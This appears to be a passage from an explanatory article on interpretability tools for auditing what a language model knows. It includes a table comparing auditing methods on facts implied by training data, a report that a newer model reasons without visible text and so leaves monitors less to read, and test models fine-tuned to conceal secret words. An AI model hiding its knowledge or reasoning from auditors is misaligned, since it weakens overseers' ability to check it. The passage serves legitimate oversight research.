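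Developers may come to depend more on tools that inspect a model's internals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

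### Which methods have faced an implied fact?

| Method | What the auditor must already know | Access needed | Test on a fact the training data only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | What to ask about | Prompts | Hidden cities, 56% correct |
| Classifier on activations | The question and a list of possible answers | Weights | None by Gekhman and colleagues |
| Activation differences | Nothing about the subject | Weights before and after training | Secret words, in narrow fine-tuning |
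| Activation oracle | What to ask about | Weights | Secret words, 21% correct |
| Natural language autoencoder | Nothing about the subject | Weights | None in the auditing game |

The two percentages aren't comparable, because the models in the word game had learned to conceal the word, while GPT-3.5 hadn't been trained to hide the city. Also, in all these tests on implied facts, researchers had planted the fact by fine-tuning the model, so they could tell a correct answer from an invented one.

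An auditor who doesn't know the answer can still use an unreliable tool to suggest one, then test that answer by other means. If an oracle suggested that City 50337 was Paris, the auditor could ask the model what people eat there, how far it is from Madrid and which river runs through it, then ask the same questions about other labels for comparison. This check requires only prompting the model, so a wrong suggestion wastes little more than the time spent asking.
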